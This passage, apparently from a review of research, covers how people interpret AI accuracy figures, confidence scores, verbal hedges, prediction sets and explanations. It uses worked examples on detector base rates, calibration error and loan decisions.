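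"90 percent accurate" normally refers to the cases in the developer's test, which may be quite unlike a reader's own. A reader might even take it to mean that each answer is nine-tenths correct. If the system flags suspicious items, she might conclude that nine in ten flags are justified, which can be badly wrong even when her cases are just like the developer's.

### When the thing to be detected is rare

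Suppose a detector of AI-written text correctly classifies 90 percent of AI-written texts and 90 percent of human-written ones. A school runs it on 100 essays, of which 5 are AI-written. The detector would flag 4 or 5 of those, but it would also flag 9 or 10 of the 95 human-written essays. A teacher who trusted every flag would accuse about twice as many innocent pupils as guilty ones.

The same calculation in probabilities is:

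P(AI-written | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

This formula is harder to follow because each percentage refers to a different group: 5 percent of all essays, 90 percent of the AI-written ones, and 10 percent of the human-written ones. Psychologists call counts such as "4 or 5 of the 14" natural frequencies. These counts all come from the same set of essays, so the reader can see that most flags fall on human-written essays because there are so many more of them.

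The base rate is the share of essays in the pile that are AI-written. The table shows the same detector's results for 1,000 essays at different base rates.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If a detector catches 9 in 10 AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 in 10 human-written ones, 9 in 10 of its flags are right only when half the essays are AI-written. At a school where 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 190 human-written essays to do as well. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. A program that labeled every essay human-written would be 95 percent accurate at this school without detecting any of the AI-written essays.

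A developer can't state what share of flags will be correct, because it doesn't know the school's base rate. It could print the two error rates separately and work through an example in counts, much as drug facts boxes show outcomes with and without a drug. The teacher would still need a rough idea of how many pupils use AI, which may be the hardest part.

### "Likely" and "very unlikely"

Words for probabilities avoid false precision, but people interpret them very differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent, "likely" as above 66, "unlikely" as below 33 and "very unlikely" as below 10. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at an American university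 what probabilities these terms were meant to convey in 13 sentences. A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70 percent. Among participants whose sentences included no numbers, the median interpretation of "very unlikely" was 33 percent, the same as for "unlikely".

A few of the test sentences were awkward because the researchers had rewritten them to contain "unlikely", which produced double negatives such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". The awkward wording probably isn't the main explanation, since the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

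Printing the numbers beside terms such as "very unlikely" helped readers interpret them. The share of best guesses outside the official range fell from 53 to 41 percent, and the median guess for "very unlikely" fell from 33 to 17 percent. A separate table of definitions, which participants could open at any time, helped less. A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. According to the summary in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), people in every sample took the terms to be closer to 50 percent than intended, and numbers in the sentence again brought their readings closer to the official meanings. In a news report on the study, Verma, Howgego and Padma give the improvement in correct readings as 27 to 40 percent.

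Most people misread the IPCC's probability terms even with the definitions in front of them, partly because the definitions are stricter than everyday usage. Budescu reports that when researchers derived new ranges from how Americans use the words, about 40 percent of British and Australian interpretations fitted them, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's ranges.

The same drift towards 50 percent would distort how people read a model card. If a developer writes that a chatbot is "very unlikely" to reveal personal data, some readers will think the risk is much higher than the developer means. If the card warns that the system is "very likely" to fail on short texts, some will take the warning too lightly.

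### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Accuracy figures are uncertain. If a system gets 90 of 100 test cases right, its true accuracy on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent. A developer might leave the range out for fear of looking unreliable.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether disclosing uncertainty in official statistics reduces trust. In one experiment, people read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some saw only this figure. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across four online experiments with 4,249 people, a numerical range lowered trust in the number very slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and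 hardly affected trust in the people who produced it. A verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in its source by 0.21.

The comparison slightly favors the range over words, because the range limits the error to about 5 percent either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess how large it might be. But in another of the experiments, halving or doubling the range did not noticeably change how uncertain people found the number. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see the number as more uncertain than the bare figure.

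Other studies largely supported these results. When 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw a range beside the unemployment rate, they recognised the uncertainty without losing trust in the figure or the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found at most a slight loss of trust in the number and none in its source. Earlier research on environmental health risks was more mixed. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 percent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 percent saw them as a sign of the opposite.

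A small loss of trust in the number isn't a failure, because someone who hadn't realised that a figure might be off should trust it a bit less after learning that it might. It is less clear whether AI companies would lose as little trust as the statisticians did, since the BBC readers already trusted the statisticians and a company has a product to sell. A range could also create a new misunderstanding. "83 to 94 percent" accounts only for chance variation in which test cases the developer drew, but a hospital could easily take it as a guarantee about its own patients.

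### Stated accuracy and experience

People act on accuracy figures. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. They made a prediction, saw a model's, and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told it had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent on a large set of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model, but those told 90 or 95 percent switched to its answer more often. A stated accuracy of 70 percent had about the same effect as no figure.

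Halfway through, participants learned how many of the first 20 cases they and the model had got right. The model's score was always 80 percent. After that, the model's stated accuracy explained 1.4 percent of the variation in how often people switched, down from 6.1 percent. In a second experiment, when the model got only 55 percent of the first 20 cases right, people treated stated accuracies of 60 and 90 percent the same. When it got all 20 right, the stated accuracy still made a difference.

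It is fairly sensible to keep trusting a developer's accuracy figure after seeing a somewhat lower score, and to stop after seeing a much lower one. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13 percent of the time, so a score of 80 percent is not a reason to reject the developer's figure. It would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 sets of 20, so anyone who sees a score that low should conclude that the figure does not apply to their cases. Most users never get such a score, though, so they have much less evidence for judging the developer's figure.

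Even people who understand a stated accuracy know only how often the system is wrong, not which of its outputs are wrong. This may be one reason why explaining the figure better does not solve the problem of deciding when to rely on the system. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made a stated accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or perform better with it.

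### Generalising from a few answers

Most chatbot users estimate its accuracy from the answers they happen to have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these estimates. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

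For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they reasoned much as they might about a person. Failure on an easy question lowered their expectations for a hard one, while success on the easy question changed little. But language models don't always fail where a person would. After seeing Llama 2, a 2023 model, solve an economics problem, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

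Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can do worse in practice when users overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn before it. Users soon see that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. They assume that the second can do any mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, so a third of its answers are wrong.

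Evidence that this happened with real models is weaker. The researchers simulated human expectations with a small language model trained on the survey and compared them with the answers of eight models. For users willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, expectations matched GPT-4 best. For users who wanted 99 percent confidence, GPT-4 came last, but only narrowly, scoring 0.379 against 0.381 to 0.392 for the others. These models are also several generations old. The general point has held up better than the ranking. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that Dreyfuss and Raux found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models.

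*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than mistakes on hard ones. In the study, 577 American adults watched a tool draw ten diagrams with one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones, but they did more to lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be.

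Bids averaged 27 cents after participants saw one error in ten, 24 after three and 21 after five. Multiplying the reward by the success rate they had seen would have given bids of 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have bid less than this because they had to write their own instructions to the tool, but that probably doesn't explain why four more errors in ten lowered the average bid by only 6 cents.

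Other experiments have also found that people react too weakly to the performance they see. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy for each task. They compared how people revised their estimates of its accuracy with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a user thinks an AI is 80 percent accurate, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen it get 8 of 10 cases right. She then sees it get 4 of the next 10 right. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to 12 in 20, or 60 percent. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have, which would leave her at about 70 percent.

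Participants also carried their estimates from one task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Biswas and colleagues treat starting each task with a fresh estimate as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one language task may well be good at another. Carrying estimates over is harder to defend in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), where people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they were not.

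### Benchmark scores and rankings

Many people see a model's ranking before they see any of its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people a page describing an AI model, then gave them one of six models from OpenAI or Anthropic to use, which was sometimes better or worse than the one described. The page gave the model's name, release year and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, creativity and speed. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the model's position on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. Such scores also have a reference class, which here is other models. A 4 for reasoning meant that a model ranked high among them, not that it solved any particular share of problems.

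Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of people's work depended on which model they used, and the description made no significant difference to it. The description did affect how people worked on the last task, which was to invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Those who thought they had a stronger model handed in text closer to the model's wording, perhaps because they checked and changed less of it.

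The page combined scores with well-known names and dates, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed. Morabito and colleagues also found that whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not. They conclude that users judge a model more by how it is presented than by how it performs. That may be too strong, because GPT-5 graded the work and its grades agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who agreed just as weakly with each other. With such a rough measure of quality, the study could easily have missed a real link between good work and a better opinion of the model.

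## Confidence scores attached to AI answers

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence score is supposed to show readers which answers to doubt. It may be a percentage, a label such as "high", or wording such as "I'm not sure, but". A score can help only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and only if the reader has a better option than accepting a doubtful answer. Several of the disappointing results below come from experiments in which readers had no better option.

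### Calibration and expected calibration error

If scores are calibrated, 80 percent of the answers marked 80 percent are right. The usual measure of how far a system falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by score, often ten groups that are each 10 points wide. For each group they take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

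ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a system assigns 90 percent confidence to 50 answers and gets 40 right, and assigns 60 percent confidence to another 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the ECE is 5 points.

Scores can have a low ECE without being useful. A system that gives every answer a score of 70 percent and is right 70 percent of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help users choose which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures how well scores discriminate between right and wrong answers, much as d' measures how well a person does.

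The table compares three invented systems. Each gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and a reader has time to check the 30 with the lowest scores.

| Scores | ECE | AUROC | Errors found in 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | about 9 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | about 18 |
| 95% on all right answers, 85% on all wrong ones | 29 points | 1 | 30 |

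The system in the last row is badly calibrated but would be the most useful if the reader knew that a score of 85 percent is a bad sign. Someone who saw only one or two of its answers would probably accept them.

Language models are closest to the middle row. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that the AUROC on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example of the consequences, a model that cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

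### Scores beside a recommendation

An early experiment found that confidence scores changed when people trusted an AI's predictions without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and an AI's. Half of them saw a confidence score, stated as how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. They chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, while participants without scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level.

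Final accuracy did not improve. The AI was right on 75 percent of cases and participants alone on 65 percent, and cases that were hard for the AI were hard for people too. Even where the AI was least confident, people were slightly less accurate. When they disagreed with it on these yes-or-no questions, the AI was more often right at every confidence level. Participants would have done best on average by always taking its answer, even when a low score gave them reason to doubt it. The researchers told some participants that they could see a person's marital status and the AI could not, but this made no clear difference. With only nine people in each of eight groups, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

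Confidence labels had a much larger effect in a later experiment, but some of them were better than any real system could provide. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study had solved about 26 percent alone. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence matched the quality of its advice, but by only 2 points, barely distinguishable from zero, where it did not.

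In the study, a case was "calibrated" if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Eight puzzles were calibrated, 7 were miscalibrated, and the other 5 had medium confidence. Calibration ordinarily describes how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy over many answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. If a system marks ten answers 30 percent and three are right, its scores are calibrated, but those three would count as miscalibrated in this study. If scores were high on every right answer and low on every wrong one, the score alone would show which answers were right. The 20 points are therefore closer to what such scores could add than to what a developer could gain by calibrating a real system.

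All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice on each. The matched and mismatched cases were different puzzles, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty or position. The first three cases never included wrong advice or mismatched confidence, which gave people an early reason to trust the labels. Of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label was reliable on only 8, yet people still followed it. That is probably the most important finding for real products, because their users seldom learn how reliable the scores are.

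Participants also rated how useful each piece of advice was on a four-point scale. Confident advice averaged 2.48 and unconfident advice 1.87, while matched and mismatched cases differed much less, averaging 2.21 and 2.09. A company that tunes its product to user ratings would have a much stronger incentive to make it sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

### When scores hardly change what people do

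Better calibration may be too subtle for people to notice. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain, or to approve a loan given a prediction that the borrower would repay. A standard statistical correction cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from about 9 points to under 1 in the rain task, and from about 6 to under 1 in the loan task. Between 30 and 35 people saw each version, and neither their trust ratings nor the correlation between the scores and their actions clearly changed.

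That is not very surprising, because hardly anyone could tell a score that is off by 9 points from one that is off by 1 over only 20 cases. Correlation is also a weak test of this correction, which moves scores up or down but largely keeps them in the same order. People who cancel more readily at higher scores will do so whether or not the scores are corrected.

Nizri and colleagues changed people's behaviour by exaggerating the scores. Research on decisions under risk suggests that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. To compensate, a display might show 90 percent where the calibrated figure is 80. With this adjustment, people's actions followed the calibrated scores more closely, although their reported trust stayed the same. The paper also describes an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which making an AI look more confident than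 it was improved people's accuracy. Both methods require a developer to display a number it knows is wrong. They would also make wrong answers with high scores more persuasive, and Fregosi and colleagues found that people readily accept confident errors.

Other studies found that showing scores had little effect. In one, summarised by Nizri and colleagues, a model's confidence in each prediction barely affected trust, while its stated and observed accuracy affected it more. In another, people classifying animals in ambiguous photographs did not benefit significantly from seeing the model's probabilities, and some became more sceptical of the model.

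Experts may have good reason to ignore confidence scores. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations. When teams revised their answers, they relied on agreement between the AI systems in 55 percent of decisions, on the players' own knowledge in 35 percent, and on confidence scores in 2.2 percent. Following the scores was right only 52.3 percent of the time.

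Teams mentioned the AIs' confidence scores in at most about 30 of their 1,440 decisions. One researcher coded these mentions from video recordings, so the count misses players who looked at a score without mentioning it. The players were sensible to rely on other information, because scores from the 16 differently designed systems were not comparable. On one question, an AI gave carbon with 93 percent confidence while another gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87 percent.

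People sometimes respond to a confidence score, but only slightly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it was not. The difference was statistically significant but would seldom be enough to make anyone reconsider a decision.

Users may also not know what a score means. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing a language model's uncertainty about medical questions, including one score for the whole answer and separate marks on parts of it. Several participants complained that they could not tell how the system calculated the values, while others said they simply trusted the AI. Many participants who saw no uncertainty display checked the answers anyway, because they knew that AI makes mistakes and perhaps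 because the search tool and links were clearly visible. A score can therefore make less difference in this setting than in an ordinary chat window.

### What people infer from a model's wording

Chatbots usually show no confidence score, so users have to judge an answer from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information users lose this way. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. They also showed people the model's answer and explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across the experiments, 301 participants judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions.

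The models' internal confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 or 0.60, a little better than guessing. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but it was missing from their explanations.

People also overestimated how often the models were right, which Steyvers and colleagues call a calibration gap. This may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers selected them to cover low and high confidence about evenly, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Participants who expected the accuracy that models reach on a more ordinary mix would have guessed too high. The choice of questions less easily explains why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that doesn't depend on how high their estimates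 were overall.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long versions (AUROC 0.54) than with a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was (0.57). The researchers suggest that training may encourage long explanations, because developers adjust models to produce answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer ones.

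The same experiments tested a remedy, which was to match the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence. Some explanations began with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure", regardless of that confidence. The researchers then kept only the judgements where the two matched. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But when people answered the exam questions themselves, their accuracy didn't improve. They mostly kept the model's answer. When they replaced it, their own answers were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the answers they had rejected.

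Zhang, Liao and Bellamy met the same obstacle, because their participants could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. Outside the laboratory, someone who reads "I am not sure" can look the answer up or ask a colleague. Experiments that leave people with only their own knowledge therefore probably understate the value of a good score, which is useful largely because it helps people choose what to check.

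### Hedges and their absence

Hedges can strongly affect reliance, although people disagree about the probabilities these words express. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 96 percent relied on one that began "I am certain it's". The effects of phrases in between were less predictable. 52 percent relied on an answer with "I'm pretty sure" and 84 percent on one with "I'm pretty confident", though most speakers would struggle to explain how the two phrases differ. The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

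In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged AI answers in a preregistered experiment with 404 people, who answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. They found that hedging reduced overreliance and made people's own answers more accurate, particularly when the hedge was in the first person. Unlike the people who answered exam questions for Steyvers and colleagues, these participants made better decisions. The gain may depend on how often the AI errs, as with any general increase in caution.

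Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a design guide that draws on this work, recommends phrases such as "I am not entirely certain that…". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with a product's actual users.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to answer exam questions and express certainty or uncertainty. When GPT-4o expressed certainty, it was wrong 11 percent of the time in English, 15 percent in Japanese and 18 percent in Mandarin. Two smaller Llama models were wrong 39 and 49 percent of the time on average.

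The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. Models hedged more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but participants gave those hedges less weight than English ones. A developer who measured only how often a model hedges would wrongly conclude that Japanese users were safer.

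Rathi and colleagues estimated the overall risk by multiplying the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on. For GPT-4o this gives 7.5 percent in English and 11.7 percent in Japanese. The ranking of languages is more informative than the exact figures, because the two shares come from different questions and participants never saw the answers themselves.

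Participants in this research relied on plain answers, which expressed no level of certainty, even more than on strongly worded ones. Models rarely hedge unless asked to, so most of their answers are plain. Users may take the lack of a hedge as a sign of confidence when the answer gives no indication either way.

### Whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Users can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but its reply is more generated text and may not reflect its internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 openly available models, which answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual answers, the average correlation between stated and internal confidence was only 0.135. Many models gave nearly every answer a high rating, so the ratings did little to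 help a reader tell which answers were more likely to be right. Adding remarks such as praise or criticism to the prompt raised the ratings without making them more informative.

Training a text-predicting model to be a chat assistant seems to make its calibration worse. In the same study, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 29 points in models with this training and 19 in models without it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar pattern in the internal probabilities of six models. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised the ECE by 13.1.

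Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model an answer, presented either as its own or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. On average, models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration. A chatbot user could try this by pasting an answer into a new conversation as their own suggestion. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers asked about all four options of each exam question. Three quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, so almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have improved calibration.

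Reported figures also depend on how they are measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its internal probability. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this reversed whether stated confidence or internal probability had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 but an ECE of 43 points. So a rating of 9 out of 10 may be a slightly better sign that an answer is right than a 7, but it isn't reliable evidence of a 90 percent chance.

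*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests in its title that a model may report high confidence because it has settled on an answer, rather than because the answer is likely to be right.

Most of this evidence comes from open models, many of them small, because researchers need a model's internal probabilities to compare them with its stated confidence. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable and may state their confidence more accurately. Stronger models tended to do better in parts of *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, but among chat-trained models, stated and internal confidence matched no more closely in larger models than in smaller ones.

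Scores for single answers are also a poor fit for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual measures miss failures in agents, which must decide repeatedly whether to act, gather evidence, check a result or ask for help. Even an agent with a 98 percent chance of getting each of 20 steps right will complete the whole task correctly only about two thirds of the time, if the errors are independent. A user who saw "98 percent" beside each step could easily overestimate the chance that the whole task was done correctly.

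### Lists of possible answers

A system can also indicate uncertainty by giving several answers instead of one. The main technique is conformal prediction, which produces a prediction set, a list that contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90 percent. In a common version, developers take past cases with known answers and record the probability the model assigned to the right answer in each. They then find a cut-off that this probability reaches in 90 percent of those cases. For a new case, the system lists every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off.

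A skin-image model might list every diagnosis it scores above 15 percent. If it gives eczema 55 percent, psoriasis 35 percent and ringworm 10 percent, the list contains eczema and psoriasis. A clearer image might produce only one diagnosis. A longer list indicates more doubt and, unlike a low percentage beside a single answer, also suggests what else to consider. The alternatives help people who can recognise a doubtful answer but cannot think of a better one.

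Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested lists of possible answers in a preregistered randomised trial. People made more accurate decisions when the length of the list varied with the model's uncertainty than when it was fixed, although both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. Varying the length therefore helped beyond the benefit of seeing several options. But this comparison can't show whether a list works better than a single answer with a good confidence score.

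*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. Calibrated probabilities let a doctor weigh the chance of each diagnosis against the harm of missing it. A prediction set that just lists eczema and psoriasis doesn't show whether the two are equally likely or one is three times as likely as the other. The doctor has to estimate that from her own knowledge, which is reasonable for a specialist but much harder for a patient.

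The 90 percent figure also has a reference class, which is the lists as a whole, and it holds only if new cases resemble past ones. It is not the chance that the list on the screen contains the right answer. Long lists might almost always include the right answer, while one-item lists, which a reader would probably trust most, miss it more than one time in ten.

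## Explanations of individual predictions

A doctor given a list of possible diagnoses must still use her own knowledge to choose between eczema and psoriasis. Explanations are supposed to help her choose by showing why the system gave its answer. Most experiments have tested feature attribution, counterfactual or example-based explanations.

### Three explanations of one loan decision

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and the bank approves anyone at 70 percent or above. A woman who owes £9,000 elsewhere and has missed two past payments gets an estimate of 62 percent, so the bank turns her down. The bank could explain its decision in any of the following ways.

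| Kind | What the bank tells her |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The average applicant gets 80 percent. Your missed payments took off 15 points, your debts took off 8, and your income added 5. |
| Counterfactual | If you had owed £4,000 instead of £9,000, we would have approved the loan. |
| Example-based | These are the five past applicants most like you. Two of them did not repay. |

Feature attribution divides the difference between her estimate and a reference point, here the average, among the inputs. In this invented model, the points simply add up. For more complicated models, developers use software such as SHAP, which varies the inputs and records how the output changes. The result may only approximate what the model does.

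To produce a counterfactual, software searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the result. Designers often limit the search to things a person could change, which is why this one mentions her debts. Her missed payments lost her nearly twice as many points, but she can't undo them. Someone who saw only the counterfactual could easily conclude that debt was the main problem.

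The example-based explanation depends on what the software counts as similar. If it had matched applicants on age and postcode, it might have picked five other people, and a different number of them might have repaid. She can't tell from the list which similarities affected the model's prediction.

None of the three explanations describes what causes people to default. Missed payments lower the model's estimate, but they may not cause default, since irregular work could lead to both. The applicant could also borrow £5,000 from her brother, use it to pay off part of her recorded debt and pass the bank's test without being any more likely to repay.

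She also cannot tell whether 62 percent is a good estimate. If the bank had trained the model on outdated records, the points would still add up and the counterfactual would still be true of the model. She can still use the explanations to check whether she really missed two payments and to learn one way to qualify next time.

### Reading too much into an explanation

In the comprehension test by Xuan and colleagues, one counterfactual explanation was that the model would have predicted a low risk of disease if your glucose had been 150 and your BMI 30. Only 53 percent of participants correctly judged a statement that followed from an explanation of this kind. A counterfactual doesn't show how important the listed factors are, and when the statement was about their importance, 39 percent recognised that they couldn't tell whether it was true.

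Participants did much better at reading a map that showed how the prediction changed as two measurements varied, with 85 percent correct. But they were significantly more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the map than from the counterfactual, such as that the map's two measurements were the most important of the seven. They rated the map and the bar chart of feature importance easier to understand than the other explanations. A designer who chose an explanation that people found clearest would therefore have picked one they were especially likely to over-interpret.

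Participants who understood more of what the explanations stated were no better at noticing what was missing. On average, participants answered "cannot infer" to 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was the right answer to four. The researchers used simple models whose workings they could describe exactly, so faulty explanations can't have caused these errors.

Xuan and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who saw attributions for single predictions drew conclusions about the model as a whole. The loan applicant would make this mistake if she told a friend that two missed payments always take 15 points off a score. One possible remedy is to print an explanation's limits beside it, for instance "this chart does not show whether a higher value raises or lowers your risk". Xuan and colleagues suggest stating limits explicitly, but they didn't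 test this.

### Accepting more answers, right and wrong

Even an explanation with no content might make a system seem more trustworthy. An example is "we declined your loan application because our system assessed it". Eiband and colleagues (2019) studied whether people would misplace their trust in such "placebic" explanations. Fok and Weld (2023) review the wider literature in *In Search of Verifiability* and report that the presence of an explanation can raise trust, whatever its quality.

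In an influential experiment on decisions as well as trust, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw its answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that favoured the AI's answer. About 100 people saw each version.

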